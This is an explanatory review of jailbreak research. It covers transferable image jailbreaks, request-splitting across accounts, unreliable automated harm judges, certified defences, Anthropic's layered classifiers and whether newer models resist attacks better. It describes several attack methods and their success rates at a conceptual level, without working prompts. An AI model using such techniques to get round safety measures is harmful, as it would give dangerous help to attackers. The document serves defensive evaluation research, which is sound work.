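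Results from 2026 show that image jailbreaks can sometimes transfer between models. In *Jailbreak Connectivity*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used the open model Qwen3-VL to build pictures that succeeded on 70.0% of harmful requests with InternVL3.5 and 78.6% with Gemma 3. The closed models GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave harmful answers in 41.9% and 47.1% of cases. This was not transfer in the strict sense, because small classifiers trained on the target models' earlier responses guided the search, so the attacker had to query each target first. The study's comparison with an earlier method, FORCE, provides stronger evidence of transfer. FORCE discourages the search from relying on features peculiar to one model, and its pictures reached 66.1% on InternVL3.5 and 74.6% on Gemma 3.

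Both methods had an easier task than the one Schaeffer and colleagues set, because they could make a different picture for each request. The 2025 explanation also allows for transfer when models represent pictures similarly, but nobody has yet measured whether these newer models do. FigStep, a third method in the comparison, writes the harmful text into the picture, so it needs no gradient, only a model that can read. It succeeded on 17.3% of requests with GPT-5.6 and 19.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, less than half as often as the optimised pictures.

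## Where methods borrowed from image research break down

Attackers could use projected gradient descent, a method from image research, almost unchanged against chatbots that accept pictures. Developers who borrowed the field's defences and its ways of testing them have had less success. Rando and colleagues argue that the cause lies in the problem itself, in a paper whose 2026 conference version is titled *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (ML is machine learning, and LLMs are large language models).

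### What image researchers could rely on

The argument rests on four advantages that image researchers had.

1. Success has a formal test. A program can compare the classifier's output with the right label.
2. Researchers can limit the allowed inputs, for example to pictures in which no pixel changes by more than 8/255.
3. An algorithm can search those inputs for the worst one by following the gradient.
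4. Developers can therefore train a classifier against the worst case, or prove that no allowed input will fool it.

Rando and colleagues argue that jailbreak researchers have none of these four advantages. Image researchers made slow progress even with them, so jailbreak researchers should expect to do worse and may be unable to tell whether they are making progress.

Nicholas Carlini, a co-author of the paper, reviewed the history of image research in a talk called *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. Researchers had written over 9,000 papers in ten years. Carlini could find out within two days whether an image defence worked, because gradient descent finds the attacks. Many published defences still failed this check. One, from a leading security conference, protected a classifier that was 92% accurate on ordinary pictures. When its designers attacked it, accuracy on a sample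 of pictures rose to 100%, which suggested that the attack was faulty. Carlini reversed the attack's direction by changing one character of the code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

The best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 also levelled off. It had improved steadily until 2020, and at that pace would have reached about 90% by 2024. It would still be too harsh to say there was "not any progress" on images, because the strongest recent models are much more accurate under attack than Mądry and colleagues' best network was in 2017. Carlini complains that so much work achieved so little on a task that any five-year-old can do. In the talk, he advised people working on AI alignment to choose problems they can solve without having to solve adversarial examples.

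### An answer that is forbidden whatever the prompt

Jailbreaks have no natural limit on inputs because of what each kind of attack is measured against. Let f be the model. An altered picture x′ succeeds if

x′ is within the limit around x, and f(x′) differs from the label of x.

A prompt p succeeds as a jailbreak if

f(p) belongs to H,

where H is the set of answers that the model should never give. The starting picture x appears in both halves of the image test, and the jailbreak test has nothing in its place. Rando and colleagues add that people who attack open models may even retrain them or delete parts of them, since they want one harmful answer and do not need the model to stay good at anything else. In image research this would have been cheating, because anyone can retrain a classifier to make mistakes.

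H also lacks a formal definition. Carlini did not know how to write a function that equals 1 when a model explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise. Even with a perfect list of forbidden answers, researchers would still have to decide what counts as a successful attack.

If a user supplies a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, the formula counts the reply as a successful jailbreak. To exclude this case, a tester has to compare the reply with what the user already had. The definition then depends on the prompt, so "forbidden whatever the input" is only approximately true.

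A split request causes the opposite problem. In a mild example, someone who wants to steal a sign asks in one chat what signposts are made of and in another which tools cut that metal. Neither answer belongs to H, but together they provide information the model might have refused to give if asked directly. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) defines the harm as a property of a set of messages that together amount to a harmful request, even if no single message does. It also assumes that nobody can list every harmful intention in advance, so developers cannot give a monitoring program a complete list to look for.

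A service that sees all the pieces of a decomposed request together can sometimes recognise the whole. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines the case where the pieces come from accounts that the service cannot connect. If three accounts each request one piece, they may belong to one attacker or to three strangers. The service sees the same requests either way, so any rule it follows must treat the attacker and the strangers alike.

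The researchers built 91 tasks that models refuse, split them into 365 pieces, and collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. They allowed a defence to block at most 1% of these requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. All ten policies they tested either exceeded these limits or failed to stop the attacks. On kinds of task that were new to the defences, at least 99% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt.

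Simple arithmetic gives a similar result. The tasks need about four pieces each. If a policy cannot tell attackers from honest users and blocks 1% of requests from both, an attacker gets all four pieces 0.99⁴ ≈ 96% of the time, and nearly always after a second try. Sun and colleagues found one favourable case, in which honest users return to established accounts while attackers use new ones, so a service can treat new accounts with more suspicion. This stops working once attackers can retry and learn from what the service blocks. The remedies they suggest, such as linking identities reliably or making new accounts costly, lie outside the model. Better safety training would not help, because the model is right to answer each piece.

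### When another model decides what is harmful

Since nobody can define H, researchers usually ask another language model whether an answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues point out that this is circular. People are not a perfect standard either, because someone without the relevant training can hardly judge whether instructions for a weapon would work.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with human labels for 6,642 answers from four open models under five kinds of attack. On samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges were right between 50% and 60% of the time on average, where guessing would score 50%. The test was harder than judging all the models' answers would have been, because people labelled only those that a separate automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed the easy plain refusals. The four judges were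 also specialised models from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

The judges also tended to make the same mistakes, so taking a vote among several of them did not solve the problem. On answers that all the other judges had misjudged, one judge was right only 17% of the time.

Such errors favour attacks that make many attempts. Best-of-N, one of the five attacks, sends up to 10,000 variations of a request and keeps the answer that a judge rates most harmful. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, 10,000 attempts will produce about ten false successes. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that attackers can also manipulate judges, and that a judge's resistance depends heavily on the wording of its instructions and on the underlying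 model.

Rando and colleagues warn that a defence may score well merely because it resembles its judge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 attacks on an unprotected chatbot produce 100 harmful answers, 60 in plain English and 40 in a code that the judge cannot read. One developer builds a filter from the same model as the judge, so it blocks all the plain answers and none of the coded ones. Another developer's filter works differently and blocks 80% of each kind. The judge detects no harmful answers with the first filter and 12 with the second, although the first lets through 40 and the second only 20.

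| Defence | Harmful answers that get through | Harmful answers the judge counts |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100 | 60 |
| Filter built from the judge's model | 40 | 0 |
| Independent filter | 20 | 12 |

The judge scores the filter built from its own model as perfect and the independent filter as flawed, although the independent filter lets through half as many harmful answers. If the attackers then used only the code, 100 harmful answers would get past the first filter and 20 past the second, and the judge would detect none of them.

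### Searching for the worst prompt

A failed attack is evidence of a strong defence only if the search was good. Rando and colleagues consider automatic search over text so inefficient that it comes close to random guessing. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) adds that jailbreak researchers have lost a useful check on their tests. An image attacker who can change a picture without limit can always win by replacing it with another one, so a defence that survives such an attack must have been tested badly. Automated attacks on chatbots already have no limit and still often fail, so researchers cannot tell from a failure whether the test was bad.

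Search has improved since then, at least for attackers with full access to a small model. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) attacked four defences that involve no randomness, using 50 harmful requests on each of three open models. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the models refused none of the requests, and in the other they refused 2%. The researchers identified refusals by their wording, which tends to exaggerate an attack's success, but the defences were clearly no longer getting the models to refuse.

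The attack's success depended heavily on how the search was designed. In shorter runs against a filter that rejects odd-looking text, the attack succeeded 88.0% of the time when it targeted the model and filter together, but only 8.0% when it targeted the model alone. A tester who took the simpler approach of targeting only the model would have concluded that the system withstood 92% of attacks. Using gradients to choose candidate tokens, an approach borrowed from image research, cut the success rate from 88.0% to 42.7%.

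The claim that only people find the worst attacks has also weakened since AISI automated the search with Boundary Point Jailbreaking. Developers can now search for some of the worst attacks on their own models, but they still cannot know how close the attacks they find are to the worst possible one.

### Guarantees that cover a few words

Image researchers can sometimes prove that a defence works without searching for attacks. In randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed for images in 2019, a program classifies many noisy copies of a picture and chooses the majority label. A small change to the picture hardly affects the collection of noisy copies, so it cannot overturn a clear majority. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that the method does not carry over directly to language models because the noise consists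 of slight continuous shifts, which cannot be applied to discrete tokens.

Text versions hide or replace tokens at random instead. Suppose a harm detector reads many copies of a prompt, each token is hidden in 80% of the copies, and the detector blocks the prompt if it flags more than half of them. An attacker who replaces d tokens can affect only the copies in which at least one of those tokens is visible. Their share is

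1 − 0.8^d.

If the detector flags 90% of the copies of the original request, replacing two tokens can affect 36% of the copies. At least 54% would still be flagged, so the block is certain to hold. Replacing three can affect 49%, which could leave only 41% flagged, so the block is no longer guaranteed. To guarantee it against 20 replaced tokens, the detector would have to hide about 97.5% of the text. That leaves about one visible token per copy of a 40-token request, which is rarely enough to recognise harm.

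Chen and colleagues derived tighter bounds for real detectors, but these still covered only a few tokens. For a detector based on GPT-4o, the guarantee covered 2.02 replaced tokens on average. For one based on Llama 3, it covered 6.41 tokens when the attacker could change only an added suffix. Within those limits, the guarantees are proven to hold even against attacks that nobody has invented yet. But a user who rewrites a request as a role-play or translates it into Zulu replaces nearly every token, which far exceeds the limits.

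Other guarantees depend on assumptions about the attack. SmoothLLM, an early defence, randomly alters characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the model's replies. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) notes that SmoothLLM's certificate assumes an attack always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. But in the paper's tests, success rates fell gradually as more characters changed, so its replacement certificate gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

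Randomness can also make a defence look better than it is. Three randomised defences had refusal rates of 62% to 88% under Chen and colleagues' attack, but the researchers did not believe these figures. The attacker could add 20 tokens, enough to turn a harmful request into one that a detector would correctly classify as harmless, so true robustness had to be much lower. The noise had probably disrupted the attack's search without removing the weakness.

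### Smaller problems with clear answers

Rando and colleagues also discuss the reply that the pixel limit was always a toy problem, as Gilmer and colleagues had complained in 2018, and that jailbreak research is messy because it finally deals with real attackers. They agree that the limit was a toy problem but defend its use. A classifier that fails against tiny changes will also fail against larger ones, so the limit gave researchers a minimum requirement and a common measure. They ask that each paper state whether it aims to expose a real danger or to advance scientific understanding. For the second aim, they recommend narrow, formally defined problems.

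Schwinn and colleagues propose tests whose results are easier to check. Researchers could test whether an attack makes a model use specific slurs, which a program can detect much more reliably than harm in general. They could also train a model to reveal a secret key only after a certain hidden input, then test whether an attack program can extract the key. The researchers would know that a successful input exists, so any failure would be due to the attack program. The 2023 tests of ARCA and GBDA on puzzles with known solutions used the same logic.

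They also want separate scores for separate kinds of harm. Some benchmarks count copying copyrighted text as a failure, but not all developers train their models to avoid it, so a low score may reflect the developer's policy rather than the model's resistance to attack. They suggest that companies keep fixed versions of closed models available to researchers so that others can repeat an experiment.

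Schwinn and colleagues concede that simple problems may draw attention away from real attacks. People discovered that putting a harmful request in the past tense, or just wording it politely, got past most leading models of the time, and automated attacks had not revealed this. Image classifiers hardened against changes within the pixel limit had likewise failed against simple changes of colour. The field needs a way to compare search programs, and the hidden-key test is a good one, but it cannot help anyone decide whether an answer about a virus is harmful.

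### Checking the answer as well as the prompt

One argument is that jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than adversarial images, because a chatbot only has to avoid certain answers in every context. An image classifier must label guacamole as "guacamole" but never give a cat that label. Rando and colleagues respond that users can request the same knowledge in many ways, including by splitting a request into parts. They also note that image researchers tried to detect adversarial images from a classifier's internal activations, and that later attacks defeated those detectors.

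Schwinn and colleagues give a good reason why detecting attacks may work better for chatbots than for image classifiers. A separate program can examine what a chatbot's prompt and answer mean. An image detector had to find a change too small to see, and the classifier's output was a single label, which looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

Anthropic built such a program for *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The company writes rules for which kinds of content are harmful and which are acceptable, and language models use these rules to generate many example prompts and answers. Smaller models then learn from the examples to recognise harmful content. When a new threat appears, the company can revise the rules and generate new examples. The original system used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. It refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic and required 23% more computation.

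Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported two weaknesses in that design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through a longer text, or have the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only to someone who had seen the prompt. Two such attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a hard science test from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%, but an attacker might find others that lower it less. They therefore built a classifier that reads each answer together with its prompt, and then looked for ways to run it with less compute.

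The final version starts with a linear probe, which takes almost no extra compute because it is a weighted sum of numbers the chatbot already produces. The probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier. For those, the decision combines both scores, weighted 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier.

Paid testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the table, an attack counts as a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

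| System | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Serious weaknesses | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one if needed | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier if needed | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

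The reduction in compute is large and easy to verify, but the gain in robustness is less certain. At the first system's rate, testers would have found an average of 3.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The questions and rewards also changed between tests, and the answers were graded by a language model, which can make mistakes. The drop in refusals looks larger when measured from the original system's rate of 0.38% than from the 0.073% of Cunningham and colleagues' rebuilt version.

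Nobody found an attack on the final system that worked on all eight questions in about 1,700 hours of trying. This is strong evidence that the system resists casual attackers, but it does not prove the system secure. Experts outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for the version with two external classifiers, using automated tools and considerable effort.

These results support the reply better than Rando and colleagues' argument would suggest, but only for subjects that a company can describe in advance and is willing to guard closely. The rules cover a few kinds of weapon, and nobody has shown that the same approach would keep refusals this low if it covered everything a chatbot should decline.

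Image research also has no equivalent of models that reason about policy before they answer, because an image classifier cannot read a rule. The evidence for OpenAI's version, deliberative alignment, is more mixed, since Shida and colleagues still got harmful answers from a model trained this way. But the reasoning gives developers another text to check for signs of harm.

### Layers with different weaknesses

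Timm and colleagues recommend checking prompts, reasoning and answers separately, and compare this with an aeroplane that can land after losing an engine. If two safeguards each miss 10% of attacks, 1% of attacks get past both when their misses are unrelated, but 10% do when they miss the same attacks.

How much layers help therefore depends on how different they are. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of the probe and the external classifier were less closely related than those of two external classifiers. Combining the probe with one classifier by averaging their scores also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, and used less compute. The probe also has an advantage under safety-capability parity, because it uses the chatbot's own internal activations. It can still miss harmful content in a cipher that the chatbot can decode, but not because it lacks the ability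 to decode the cipher.

Unlike engine failures, though, attacks are deliberate, and an attacker can look for a prompt that defeats every layer at once. The adaptive attacks that beat 12 published defences in 2025 are a reason to test a layered system as a whole, with attackers who know how it works. Rando and three colleagues object that companies make this difficult because their systems are complex and partly secret. Outsiders cannot tell whether an attack failed because the defence is sound or because they did not know what to attack. Rando and one of those colleagues, Carlini, now work at Anthropic, whose classifiers are among the systems this objection concerns.

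The systems also change without notice. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' scores on its test vary from day to day, and takes this as evidence that companies are adjusting their safeguards. According to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them across models.

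### Whether newer models are harder to attack

The last reply is that the field is making progress, because newer models resist attacks that broke older ones. Government tests support this for some models and subjects. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that the best-protected models now require longer and more sophisticated attacks for certain kinds of malicious request, though all remain vulnerable. Davies reported that attack time rose from 10 minutes to seven hours, which is too large an increase for a faulty judge to explain.

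Newer models are not always safer, however. Davies found that a model's general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to jailbreaks, and that models with public weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. In Timm and colleagues' tests, the expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had as many or more in the other four areas. Two of the newer models withstood every attack in that study, but so did their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

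Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but they see hardly any improvement in the worst case. They consider a model insecure in the worst case if rare attacks can make it give harmful answers, however long those attacks take to find. Government testers and Anthropic instead measure how much time and how many attempts an attack takes. This measure is useful for a system that nobody can prove secure, since most people give up long before seven hours. However, the result depends on the skill and tools of the people who tried. One person's seven hours of work can also help many other attackers, because a universal jailbreak works on many requests until the developer finds it.
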